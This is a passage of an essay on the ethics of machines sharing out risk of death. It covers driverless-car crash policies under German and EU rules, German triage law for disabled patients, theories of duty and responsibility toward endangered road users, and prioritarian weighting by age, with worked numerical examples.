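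The opposing arguments are mostly about whether a chance is the right thing to share out. *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007), by Iwao Hirose, argues that we should distribute the good of being saved, and that giving someone a chance is not the only way to respect them. Adams argues that weighted lotteries fail to treat each person with equal respect. If the choice is between saving David and saving five others, David could complain that his chance is a fifth of theirs although his claim is just as strong. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that we should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness.

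Broome's position seems the most suitable for a machine. A car that used a weighted lottery would, one time in six, steer towards five people to spare one, and other road users could not predict when. Using a lottery only for ties, such as when two equally ill patients need the same donated lung, would not reduce the number of people saved and would still give each person a chance.

### Rules for driverless cars in Germany and the EU

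Lawmakers have adopted the ban on ranking people but have been less clear about whether the number of victims may count. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission of fourteen lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others. Rule 9 of its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asked Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He replied that it should not decide by personal characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable.

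The two statements about numbers look inconsistent, but the Ethics Commission explains the difference by when the decision is made. It follows the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2006 on the Aviation Security Act that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would degrade them to mere instruments. But someone who programs a car in advance does not yet know who the victims will be. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. It therefore thinks that programming a car to minimise victims could be justified if it reduces the risk to every road user equally.

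That condition is hard to meet. In the running example, a policy of choosing A instead of B makes most people safer but increases the risk to anyone who is the cyclist in more than about 55% of such encounters. The vaccination argument does not justify A to them, even though A has the fewest expected deaths. The commission also could not agree about cases much like Taurek's, where several people are already in imminent danger and the only issue is how many to save. It found saving as many as possible reasonable in such cases, but recommended further study.

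Germany put the ban on ranking into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. According to the Library of Congress (2021), a driverless car's accident avoidance system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weight lives by characteristics such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The Act does not repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims.

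EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system may not weight people by personal characteristics. It also may not prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it, which would rule out the policy that Mercedes-Benz announced in 2016. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for cars that park themselves and left these provisions unchanged.

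The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to take road users' vulnerability into account. This is compatible with the ban if "vulnerable" means physically exposed, since a cyclist has no metal shell whatever her age or health. The distinction is less clear for wheelchair users, whom the regulation lists among the road users that a car must detect. From the wheelchair, the software can infer how the person moves and how little protection they have, but also that they have a disability. Giving the person more room because of their movement and exposure seems permissible, though an outside observer could not tell from the car's path whether the software was responding to those or to the disability.

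These bans all apply to emergencies, so they do not directly govern a car's lane position in ordinary traffic.

### Disabled patients and scarce intensive care

German law on hospitals has had to specify more precisely which facts about a person may count. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with severe disabilities complained that nothing protected them if intensive care units ran out of places. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021) summarises the ruling in their favour. Germany's constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and the court held that the legislature had violated it by failing to act when lives were at stake.

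The court was worried about guidelines that listed other illnesses and "frailty" as signs that treatment was less likely to succeed. Although the guidelines prohibited giving anyone lower priority for being disabled, a doctor might still treat a disability as a sign of other illness, or assume that a disabled patient had poor prospects. The court still allowed doctors to consider how likely a patient is to survive the acute illness, but not how long the patient would live afterwards. It also said that human dignity forbids weighing life against life, but that the legislature may set criteria for distributing scarce treatment.

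Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. As the Law Library of Congress explains in *Germany* (2025), doctors had to decide whom to treat by current and short-term survival chances alone, and could not use disability, age or frailty as criteria. Two experienced doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree. Doctors could not withdraw treatment from one patient to give it to another with better prospects. The rules applied only when an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage.

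In a decision published in November 2025, the court declared section 5c void after doctors complained that it restricted their freedom to practise their profession. It ruled that the power to regulate the matter belonged to the states, not the federal government. The court did not decide whether the criteria were acceptable, and the 2021 duty to protect disabled patients still applies. Wahlen (2025), in *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, asked Berlin's government what it would do. The government replied in December 2025 that the states were discussing a joint approach. In April 2026 disability organisations were still calling for legislation, in the Deutscher Behindertenrat's *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*.

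The Deutscher Behindertenrat's proposal goes further than section 5c. Once doctors have found that several patients have a real chance of surviving with intensive care, it would forbid them to compare those chances. Suppose one bed is free and two patients will die without it. Treatment would give one an 80% chance of surviving and the other a 40% chance. Section 5c would have given the bed to the first patient, resulting in 1.2 expected deaths. If the hospital tossed a coin instead, there would be 1.4 expected deaths.

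A serious argument for the proposal is that some disabilities lower the chance of surviving an acute illness, so a rule that uses only survival chances can still disadvantage disabled people as a group. The headnotes in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) state that the constitution prohibits indirect as well as direct discrimination. But the second patient gains a chance at the bed only because the first loses a larger one, and a rule that ignored the difference between 80% and 40% would be hard to defend to the first patient. Section 5c seems the better compromise, provided that doctors estimate survival chances from each patient's condition and not from stereotypes.

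### An old pedestrian's bones

Section 5c let doctors consider how illness affected a patient's survival, but not use age as a criterion in itself. A similar problem arises with cars, because an impact that a young adult survives can easily kill someone of 80. Suppose a driverless car has to pass between an older pedestrian and a younger one, and a collision would kill the older one 40% of the time and the younger one 10% of the time.

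| Car's position | Chance of hitting older person | Chance of hitting younger person | Older person's fatality chance | Younger person's fatality chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 1% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0050 |
| Nearer the younger person | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.16% | 0.0036 |

Software without data on age has no basis for leaving the middle, where the older person is four times as likely to die as the younger one. Moving towards the younger person cuts expected deaths by more than a quarter and brings the two people's chances of dying closer together.

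Whether equal status forbids this depends on how the car uses a person's age. The view clearly rules out treating an older person's death as less bad, or worse, than a younger person's. But the car could use age only to estimate how likely each person is to die, and then count every percentage point of risk the same. This use passes the test of keeping fatality chances fixed and changing only the traits. The German and EU provisions arguably leave room for such estimates, since they forbid "weighting" people by their characteristics, but Rule 9 does not, since it forbids "any distinction".

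If machines could use estimates of fragility, cars would keep further away from a fragile person, but an intensive care system could give that person's bed to somebody else. Someone who wants machines to count fragility only when it helps the fragile person is giving priority to the fragile, and needs an argument other than equal status.

Even so, there is a good reason to be stricter with cars than with hospitals. Two doctors can examine a patient, but a car would have to guess fragility from height, posture or the way someone walks, and would put more risk on people who merely look strong. It might pass closer to a young woman with brittle bones because she walks briskly. The constitutional court was worried about this kind of stereotyping.

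A manufacturer could avoid the guess by treating every pedestrian as fragile. If the software assumed that any collision with a pedestrian had a 40% chance of killing them, the car would slow down and leave more room around all pedestrians. Older people would benefit most, and nobody would have to identify them. Travel would be slower, and passengers might face more risk when the car brakes hard. The method cannot help in the example above, because both people are on foot and the software would treat them alike, but it works for the more common choice between a pedestrian's safety and a passenger's convenience.

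### When sensors miss some people more often

Software can apply the same rule to everyone and still leave some people in more danger, because it can protect only the people its sensors detect. If a car fails to detect 1 in 1,000 adults who cross in front of it and 3 in 1,000 children, and one in five of these failures is fatal, an adult who crosses has a 0.02% chance of being killed and a child has a 0.06% chance, even though the code does not rank adults above children.

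A gap like this could arise without anyone intending it. A child fills less of a camera image than an adult at the same distance, and a parked car hides a child more easily. Software trained on photographs may also be worse at detecting people who rarely appear in them. A driverless car sees the same person in many successive frames and may also have radar or laser sensors, which should narrow the gap but may not close it.

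The EU's 2026 rules for self-parking cars leave room for such a gap in safety tests. The car must keep a safe distance based on the "smallest relevant object", which the European Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, and several of the tests use one of that size. The rules also require the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, and the approval authority can ask for additional test scenarios. But the definition sets no minimum height, so a test could comply with it without using a dummy as small as a toddler.

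The obvious way to equalise the risks is to train the software on more images of children, or to have the car brake even when it is less certain that a small shape is a person. It would be absurd to do it by making the car worse at noticing adults. Extra braking makes the car more likely to be hit from behind, because it will sometimes stop for shadows. Better training and extra braking both correct an error in the estimate of who is there, without ranking a child's life above an adult's.

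The choice is harder when engineers cannot fix everything at once. Suppose that missed detections in a large fleet kill 40 adults and 6 children a year, that a child is three times as likely as an adult to die in each encounter, as before, and that the engineers have time for one improvement. They could prevent 10 of the adult deaths, or prevent 4 of the children's deaths, which would bring a child's risk down to an adult's. Minimising deaths favours the first improvement, which would leave a child four times as likely as an adult to die in each encounter. Someone who thinks that equal status means an equal chance of protection would choose the second, even though six more people would die each year than under the first. The ban on weighting people in emergencies does not settle this, but it should not stop the engineers from recording pedestrians' ages in their test data, because they could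 not detect the gap without them.

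## Duties to people a machine endangers

The people who build and use a driverless car may owe a cyclist extra protection because the car endangers her, even if her life has gone as well as the passenger's. Such views base protection on a relation between people, such as dependence or responsibility for a danger, rather than on anyone's well-being. One of these views gives a better argument for option B than equality or priority does, but it depends on facts a car can rarely observe, such as why somebody is in the road.

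### Goodin on dependence

Most people think they have special duties to their children, friends and clients. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, an essay on the blog Ethics of Global Responsibility, describes a common explanation that people take on these duties voluntarily, as they do when they make a promise. Goodin rejects this explanation in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). Parents' duties are hard to explain this way, because even a couple who never planned to have a baby have to feed it. According to *Parental Responsibility*, on the same blog, Goodin finds it implausible to model what parents owe their children on promises and contracts.

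His own explanation is that the baby depends on them. The more vulnerable others are to a person's actions and choices, the greater that person's special responsibility to protect them. If parents' duties come from this vulnerability, people can have similar duties to strangers with whom they have no agreement.

Vulnerability in this sense is always vulnerability to someone. *The Vulnerability Principle*, which summarises the book, stresses that need creates a duty only for those who are specially able to help. If an airline passenger stops breathing, the duty falls first on whoever on board knows how to resuscitate him. A cyclist beside a driverless car is also clearly vulnerable in this sense, because her safety over the next second depends largely on the car's software, and so on the company that wrote it.

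But the passenger also depends on the software, perhaps more than the cyclist does, because the passenger cannot brake or get out. Suppose we measure dependence by how much the car's choice can change a person's chance of dying. Across options A, B and C, the cyclist's chance varies by 12 percentage points and the passenger's by 16. A duty proportional to dependence would then favour the passenger and option A, as minimising expected deaths does.

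The same essay imagines a trolley that can go towards five people who are able to step off the track or towards one who is unconscious, and it favours sending the trolley towards the five. A utilitarian would agree without giving priority to the helpless, because if each of the five has a 5% chance of failing to get clear, the expected deaths are 0.25 against 1. Dependence explains why a company owes care to everyone its car might hurt, but it gives much less guidance on how to divide a danger between two people who both depend on the car. Who created the danger seems to matter for that decision.

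### Kauppinen on who created the danger

Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* starts with three students who race home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop in time and could avoid them only by steering onto a footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Minimising deaths means hitting the man, and Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the students' recklessness created the danger and the man did nothing to cause it. The students are *liable* to the risk, meaning that directing it at them would not violate their rights, even though they don't deserve to die.

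In a second case, misleading signs send three marathon runners off their route and into traffic. They cause the danger just as the students did, but they had no way of knowing. Nobody is liable here, so the driver should steer towards a lone pedestrian to save the three. To be responsible for a dangerous situation, a person must meet three conditions:

1. They were in a position to know that their action carried a real risk of creating such a situation.
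2. They could have done something else without unreasonable cost to themselves or others.
3. They acted voluntarily.

The runners fail the first condition. The students would fail the second if they had been fleeing a terrorist attack. If only one of two people meets all three conditions, a third party who can direct the danger should normally direct it towards that person.

Kauppinen concludes that a driverless car's software should by default put more of the risk on the user. In one case, Jerry looks after his car well, but a freak fault sends it towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or take Jerry into a ravine. Jerry has done nothing wrong, but he knew that a heavy machine moving fast near unprotected people might one day force such a choice, and he could have stayed at home. The chance that Janey's sunbathing would force one was negligible, so Jerry is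 slightly liable and Janey is not. A human driver in Jerry's place might still be allowed to save his own life, but that reason doesn't apply to a programmer, whose life is not at stake.

Since Jerry's liability is low, the car could randomise, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking his life and a 1/5 chance of risking hers. If either crash would be fatal half the time, he would have a 40% chance of dying and she would have a 10% chance. Expected deaths are 0.5 whatever odds the car uses, so this lottery does not increase them, unlike a weighted lottery between saving one person and saving five.

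Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that a user like Jerry was merely unlucky, since he did only what every other user does. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability, because the issue is who should bear a risk that Jerry chose to create. That seems right when the choice was free. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, also thinks that people who choose cars should bear more of the risk than pedestrians and cyclists, who impose little on others. But when he compares driverless cars with ordinary ones, he counts such choices only if everyone has roughly equal access to the safer alternative, and many drivers could not afford a driverless car.

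The same limit should apply to passengers. Someone who cannot walk far or cycle, and who has no bus service, could avoid cars only with unreasonable hardship. A default that puts the danger on "the user" also puts it on a four-year-old in a child seat, who did not choose the trip.

### What responsibility implies for the running example

Suppose that, because the passenger chose to travel by car, each percentage point of risk to the cyclist counts w times as much as a point of risk to the passenger. Moving from A to B takes 10 points off the cyclist's risk and adds 12 to the passenger's, so B is better than A when

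10w > 12

which holds when w is above 1.2. Moving from B to C takes off 2 points and adds 4, so C is best when w is above 2. The 4-to-1 odds for Jerry and Janey, read as a weight, would select C.

A defender of B has to explain why the cyclist's 10 points could matter more than the passenger's 12, and this argument provides an explanation. Because the same weight applies to small risks, the argument also supports giving cyclists extra room in ordinary traffic, where the logarithmic prioritarian rule has almost no effect.

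It is much less clear how large w should be. Unlike Janey, the cyclist also chose to enter traffic and could foresee that a vehicle might have to swerve around her. A bicycle endangers other people far less than a car does, which supports a weight above 1, but the argument doesn't determine the exact number. Someone who thinks a weight of 1.1 is enough should still choose A.

### A child who runs into the road

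A four-year-old who chases a ball into the road causes the danger as directly as the students did. But she cannot know what might follow, and it is doubtful that her running is voluntary in the relevant sense, so her case is much closer to that of the lost runners. A parent may have been careless, but the car cannot shift the danger onto the parent, and the parent's fault does not weaken the child's claim.

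A rule that equates responsibility with breaking traffic rules gives a badly wrong result when the rule-breaker is a child too young to be liable. Suppose the car can brake in a straight line, which gives the child a 40% chance of dying, or swerve, which gives its adult passenger a 25% chance. If both risks count in full, the car swerves. If the software counts a rule-breaker's risk at half, as the responsibility term in a planner like Munich's could, the child's 40% counts as 20% and the car brakes in a straight line. The discount adds 0.15 expected deaths and puts all the danger on the child.

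To avoid this, the car would have to tell a child, a reckless student and a lost runner apart. Kauppinen doubts that cars will make such judgements in the near future, and suggests that human drivers might take over when these judgements matter. Better image recognition may help a car identify a small child or read a runner's race number, but its cameras would not show that a sign two streets away was wrong. Handing over control is also unlikely to help in an emergency. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, cites simulator experiments in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of their surroundings, while a typical accident leaves one or two seconds to react.

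A simpler policy would lead to most of the same decisions. The car would follow Hübner and White's limit on steering at uninvolved bystanders, and it would never discount the risk to anyone on the road. It would spare the man on the footpath and give the child's life full weight. The decision would differ in the marathon case, where the car would endanger three runners rather than one pedestrian. That is a real drawback, but probably a rare one, and the policy has the advantage that the car would not have to guess why people are in front of it.

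### Ethical Valence Theory

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, turn duties to road users into a procedure called Ethical Valence Theory. Everyone near the car has a claim not to be hurt by it, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a *valence*, a rank based on how acceptable the public finds it to protect people of that kind. The designers choose a *moral profile*, a rule for combining claims and valences. The car uses this procedure only when none of its possible actions is acceptable.

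One sample ranking puts children on foot first, followed by older pedestrians, children in vehicles, older people in vehicles, adult pedestrians and finally adults in vehicles. Under one of two sample profiles, *risk-averse altruism*, the car protects the highest-ranked person as long as its passengers face no severe risk. Under the other, *threshold egoism*, it protects its passengers as long as nobody ranked above them faces a severe risk. A collision usually counts as severe when it changes someone's velocity enough to give about a 10% chance of serious injury. The threshold is a change of 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for a vehicle's occupants in a frontal crash.

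Evans and colleagues work through a case in which a driverless car carrying a child and two adults has to hit a child on foot, a wall, or another car carrying a child and an older person. They calculate harm by multiplying the change in velocity by a factor for physical vulnerability, and they allow for a 20% chance that the car ends up on a path next to the intended one.

| Speed | Profile | What the car hits | Expected harm to its passengers | Expected harm to the pedestrian |
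|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Altruism | Pedestrian | 2.46 | 12.57 |
| 54 km/h | Egoism | Wall | 12.64 | 1.57 |
| 27 km/h | Altruism | Wall | 4.86 | 0.56 |
| 27 km/h | Egoism | Pedestrian | 1.12 | 4.51 |

At the lower speed, the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the child. At the higher speed, every collision is severe, so each profile reaches its limit and switches to protecting the other side. An owner who selected "altruism" might be shocked to learn that the car would then hit the child, and near the threshold a slight difference in speed could determine who gets hurt. Evans and colleagues accept that such an abrupt switch may look extreme and say that many compromises are possible.

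The theory is a tool for implementing different policies and is not presented as an account of what morality requires. Both profiles give passengers some special protection because passengers expect their own car to favor them. On the responsibility view, by contrast, passengers' responsibility for the danger is a reason to give them less protection.

A ranking by age would conflict with the German and EU bans on weighing personal characteristics. Evans and colleagues note the German guideline and suggest ranking types of road user instead. Three of the four results above would stay the same, because they don't depend on anyone's age. In the fourth, the fast egoistic car chooses the wall because the people in the other car rank above its passengers by age. Without that ranking, the car might hit them instead.

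### More room for cyclists without ranking people

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by fourteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission, proposes a way to help exposed road users without ranking individuals. Under Recommendation 5, researchers would compare each category of road user's share of deaths and injuries with its share of the time people spend on the road. If cyclists' share of deaths and injuries were far higher than their share of road time, regulators could require cars to slow down near them or give them more room, even if this left less room for others.

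The experts add the conditions that the car can detect the group reliably and that helping one group does not raise the total harm to another above its current level. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that human drivers in some region kill 100 car occupants and 30 cyclists a year.

| Cars on the road | Car occupants killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | 100 | 30 | 130 |
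| Driverless, fewest deaths | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Driverless, more room for cyclists | 70 | 17 | 87 |

The last policy meets the condition on harm because car occupants are still safer than they were with human drivers, although two more people die than under the policy with the fewest deaths. The experts say that such programming would correct an inequality without giving cyclists' safety greater value. The second part of that claim is hard to accept here, because ten more occupants die so that eight fewer cyclists do. The correction may be justified, but it does give cyclists extra weight. Whether a policy meets the condition also depends on when the condition is applied. Once the policy in the second row is the norm, the "current level" for car occupants is 60, and the same change would violate the condition.

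This extra weight, like the EU's rule on road users' vulnerability, is compatible with a ban on using personal traits, because anyone riding a bicycle gets the additional room and loses it on switching to a taxi. The experts do include young children and wheelchair users among those who may need more caution, partly because children's movements are hard to predict. But a car can often respond to the movement itself by slowing down whenever it cannot predict where someone will go, whether that person is a toddler or a drunk adult.

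Recommendation 6 extends the same policy to emergencies. The experts doubt that anyone can identify exactly when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma, and they think it may be impermissible for a car to select a particular person to hit. They would accept a car's behaviour in a dilemma by default if it had followed the right principles throughout the lead-up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. This avoids the sudden switch to a separate procedure that causes trouble for Ethical Valence Theory. But a lane-keeping policy that distributes tiny risks sensibly might still distribute large ones badly, and the recommendation doesn't include a way for engineers to check whether it does.

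### The helmet problem

Lin describes a car that is about to crash and can hit either of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose the collision would kill the rider with a helmet 20% of the time and the rider without one 40% of the time. A car that minimises expected deaths will always hit the rider with the helmet, who is then worse off for having been careful.

This problem affects many views besides utilitarianism. Maximin and the rule that equalises risks also tell the car to hit the cyclist with the helmet, because a 20% risk of death gives both a lower maximum and a smaller gap between the cyclists than a 40% risk. Prioritarians reach the same result if the two cyclists are otherwise alike. Equal status permits this choice, since a helmet changes a person's chance of dying without making their life count for less. Dependence also supports it, because the cyclist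 without a helmet has more to lose from the car's choice.

Lin warns that the policy may encourage people to ride without helmets. A little arithmetic suggests that the real incentive is weak. Suppose that over some period a cyclist can expect c ordinary crashes, and d occasions on which a car must choose between them and a cyclist of the other kind. With a helmet, their expected risk of death is roughly

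0.2c + 0.2d

and without one it is 0.4c, because the car always spares them in the forced choice. The helmet remains safer unless d is greater than c, so forced choices would have to be more common than all other crashes put together. People might still react to alarming news stories, but a cyclist who understood the numbers would keep the helmet on.

The responsibility view doesn't support the argument that a cyclist without a helmet has been reckless and should bear the risk. Going without a helmet makes someone easier to kill but does not create a situation in which the car must hit somebody. Hitting that cyclist would also double the expected deaths, from 0.2 to 0.4. Evans and colleagues, discussing the motorcycle version, add that hitting the rider without a helmet would look like a machine punishing people for breaking the law.

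The car could also ignore helmets. If it then chose at random, expected deaths would be 0.3, or 0.1 more than the minimum. Participants in Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) preferred random chance to an informed decision, and Evans and colleagues say that it might be wise to leave helmets out. Ignoring helmets seems the best of the three replies, though fairness supports it better than incentives do. A car that counted helmets would hit the cyclist wearing one, so the helmet she bought to protect herself would lead the car to spare a stranger at her expense.

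The software may treat a car's metal shell as a reason to give cyclists more room, even though the people inside paid for that protection, because the shell, unlike a helmet, is part of a machine that endangers others. If two cars weigh the same, a planner that preferred to hit the one with better airbags would likewise penalise its owner for a precaution that endangers nobody else.

### Special protection in war

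Humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, also protects people according to their situation. The Geneva Conventions require each side to care for the wounded, including enemies, and allow only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first. Soldiers may not attack an enemy whose wounds have put him out of action unless he starts fighting again. Children are entitled to special respect, and the 1977 Additional Protocol gives disabled people the same protection as the wounded if they need medical care and take no part in hostilities. These rules mostly require care and restraint. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage, but it does not give a child's death more weight than an adult's.

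Talks on autonomous weapons have addressed these protections mainly through the general duty to obey humanitarian law. In March, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that a draft text proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that select and engage targets without human intervention, so that they comply with that law. That wording covers a wounded soldier or a disabled civilian only indirectly. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, with an agreed set of elements for a possible instrument. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed in November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)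 attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

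## Whether the old, the young or the disabled count as worse off

Giving priority to people with worse lives can put more of the danger on fragile people. An 80-year-old is more likely than a young adult to die from the same impact, but has usually had far more life. Someone who dies at 20 is worse off overall than someone who dies at 75 after decades of similar quality, so a prioritarian who compares whole lives has a reason to protect the young adult first. Disabled people face a related problem, because a belief that their lives go less well can strengthen or weaken their claim to be saved.

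### Sixty years against ten

Suppose a system can save only one of two people. One is 20 and would live to 80 if saved, and the other is 75 and would live to 85. If every year is equally good, each person's lifetime well-being is the number of years they live. The table uses the prioritarian curves from earlier, where a higher γ gives more priority to the worse off.

| Weighting | Gain from saving the 20-year-old | Gain from saving the 75-year-old | Ratio |
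|---|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian) | 80 − 20 = 60 | 85 − 75 = 10 | 6 |
| Square root (γ = ½) | √80 − √20 = 4.47 | √85 − √75 = 0.56 | 8 |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | ln 80 − ln 20 = 1.39 | ln 85 − ln 75 = 0.125 | 11 |
| −1/w (γ = 2) | 0.0375 | 0.0016 | 24 |

Even a utilitarian who counts years of life strongly favours the younger person. Priority for the worse off strengthens this preference, because the older person has already had 75 years and each further year counts for less. With logarithmic weights, a system would choose an 11% chance of death for the 75-year-old over a 1% chance for the 20-year-old.

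Suppose the cyclist in the running example is the 75-year-old and the passenger is the 20-year-old. The cyclist is then exposed, fragile and worst-placed. Moving from A to B would still cut the cyclist's risk by 10 percentage points and raise the passenger's by 12, but with logarithmic weights the passenger's loss counts about 13 times as much as the cyclist's gain. The rule therefore selects A, which leaves the cyclist with a 30% chance of dying. If the two swapped ages, the rule would select C.

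These figures come from the ex post version of prioritarianism. The ex ante version favours the young much less when risks are small, because a 20-year-old who will almost certainly reach 80 has nearly as good a prospect as the 75-year-old. With logarithmic weights, the ratio falls to about 6.4.

The ex post curve gives odd results for very young children. Saving a four-year-old who would live to 80 counts more than twice as much as saving the 20-year-old, and saving a one-day-old baby counts more than seven times as much. Some philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, think death is less bad for a newborn than for a young adult, because a newborn has hardly any psychological connection to its own future. A prioritarian can accept this by counting a life from some point after birth, but would then have to specify that point.

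### The fair innings argument

Many people who favour the young appeal to fairness rather than to the number of years saved. Under the "fair innings" argument, which John Harris described in 1985, everyone should have an equal chance to reach some threshold age. Years beyond that age are a bonus, so people who have not yet reached it may take priority over those who have.

A threshold creates a sharp break between people who are almost alike. If the threshold is 70, a patient of 69 has a fair-innings claim that a patient of 71 lacks, even if treatment would give each ten more years. A curve avoids this break. With logarithmic weights, the younger patient's claim is only about 3% stronger.

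The philosopher Greg Bognar defends a prioritarian version of the argument. Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings?*, quote his thought experiment about two patients, aged 20 and 70, and a single dose of a drug. Either patient would live ten more years in good health with the drug. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer one to the other, but Bognar's fairness argument favours the 20-year-old, who has had much less life. With logarithmic weights, the younger patient's claim is about three times as strong. The 70-year-old would have to gain 35 years to have an equal claim.

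Adler and colleagues compare a younger and an older person with the same income and the same chance of surviving each year of life. They prove that both the ex ante and the ex post versions of prioritarianism always favour the younger person more, relative to the older one, than utilitarianism does. These versions don't always favour the younger person outright, since a young patient who would probably die next year anyway might gain much less from treatment than an older one.

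Age also differs from most grounds for giving someone less protection, because nearly everyone can expect to be both young and old. A lasting policy that favours the young makes the same people safer early in life and less safe later. Someone who did not know their own age might well want such a policy. But today's 75-year-olds had no driverless cars to protect them when they were 20, so they would lose safety now without having gained any earlier.

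It is also hard to say how long a fair innings should be. *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* argues that life expectancy at birth, a common choice, is a poor basis for distributing health care equally across and between generations. Suppose life expectancy at birth was 65 for someone who is now 70, and is 80 for a baby born today. The 70-year-old has had a full innings by the first figure but is ten years short by the second. The paper considers a biological limit on the human life span more suitable. A prioritarian curve needs no such limit, but someone still has to choose how sharply it bends.

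Another objection is that age is only a rough guide to how well a life has gone, especially among the old, since one 75-year-old may have spent forty years in poverty or pain that another escaped. The argument that the young are worse off also holds only when they may die. A 20-year-old who will reach old age whatever a hospital does is not worse off over her whole life just because she has lived only 20 years so far.

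### How badly off someone is now

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a painkiller. An 80-year-old who has had a good life is in severe pain, and a 30-year-old who has had a hard life is in milder pain. The drug would do the older patient twice as much good, but his lifetime well-being is 80 and the younger patient's is 25. Under logarithmic weights, a small benefit counts in inverse proportion to lifetime well-being, so the younger patient has the stronger claim (1/25 against 2/80), even though most doctors would treat the worse pain first.

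This supports the view that what matters is how badly off someone is now. *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims* (2015) calls such principles "time-relative". It accepts that Bognar's argument is among the strongest for rationing care by age, but holds that it is incomplete because time-relative principles could complement it. If the two kinds of principle are combined, present suffering could decide many cases if it has independent weight, but will almost never affect a decision if it only breaks ties between equal lifetime claims.

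Adler defends the lifetime measure. In one argument for it, two people take turns at being well off, each having a good decade while the other has a bad one. Their lives are equally good overall. A rule based only on the present would keep moving resources to whoever was doing badly at the time, and if every transfer wasted a little, both would end up with worse lives.

Attending to the present would help old people less than one might expect when lives are at stake. One way to apply the view is to apply the curve to each year's well-being separately and then add up the results. Bognar's two patients then have equal claims, since each would gain ten good years. But in the first example, the 20-year-old's claim is still six times as strong, because she has 60 years left rather than 10. If the 75-year-old is in pain and each of her remaining years would be only a quarter as good as the 20-year-old's,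 square-root weights give her 5 units against 60. That is more than the 2.5 a utilitarian would give her, but pain still weakens her claim to be rescued. The present-based view favours her much more when she needs pain relief.

### The social value of risk reduction

Real policies usually change people's chances of dying by small amounts, so economists need a measure that works for small changes. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, defined the *social value of risk reduction* as the rate at which the total value of a policy rises when one person's chance of survival rises slightly. Adler's later work applies this to the current year of a life that may last many more. For a utilitarian,

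social value = expected lifetime well-being if the person survives the year − lifetime well-being if the person dies now

For an ex post prioritarian, the formula is the same except that every level of lifetime well-being first goes through the curve g:

social value = expected g(lifetime well-being) if the person survives the year − g(lifetime well-being if the person dies now)

If one person's value is three times another's, lowering the first person's risk by 1 in 100,000 does as much good as lowering the second person's by 3 in 100,000. The ratios of 6, 8, 11 and 24 above are of this kind, in a simple case where everyone knows how long each person would live.

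In a 2021 simulation, Adler and his co-authors estimated these values for the American population. They combined survival figures with the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of income, and assumed that people stay at the same percentile all their lives and spend what they earn each year. They measured a year's well-being as the logarithm of that year's income. The value of reducing someone's risk fell with age under every utilitarian and prioritarian rule they tested. It rose with income under utilitarianism. Under the prioritarian rules, it hardly changed with income when γ was 1 and fell when γ was 2.

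Chapter 5 of Adler's 2025 book gives the numbers for 25 equal-sized groups, one for each combination of five ages and five income levels. Typical incomes run from about $22,000 in the poorest fifth to $135,000 in the richest, and Adler adjusts them for how earnings change with age. At each age, the death rate is 1.5 times the middle fifth's in the poorest fifth and three-quarters of it in the richest. Adler counts a year lived on $1,000 as adding nothing to lifetime well-being. The table scales each row so that the value for a poor 60-year-old is 1.

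| Rule | Age 20, poorest | Age 20, richest | Age 40, poorest | Age 40, richest | Age 60, poorest | Age 60, richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
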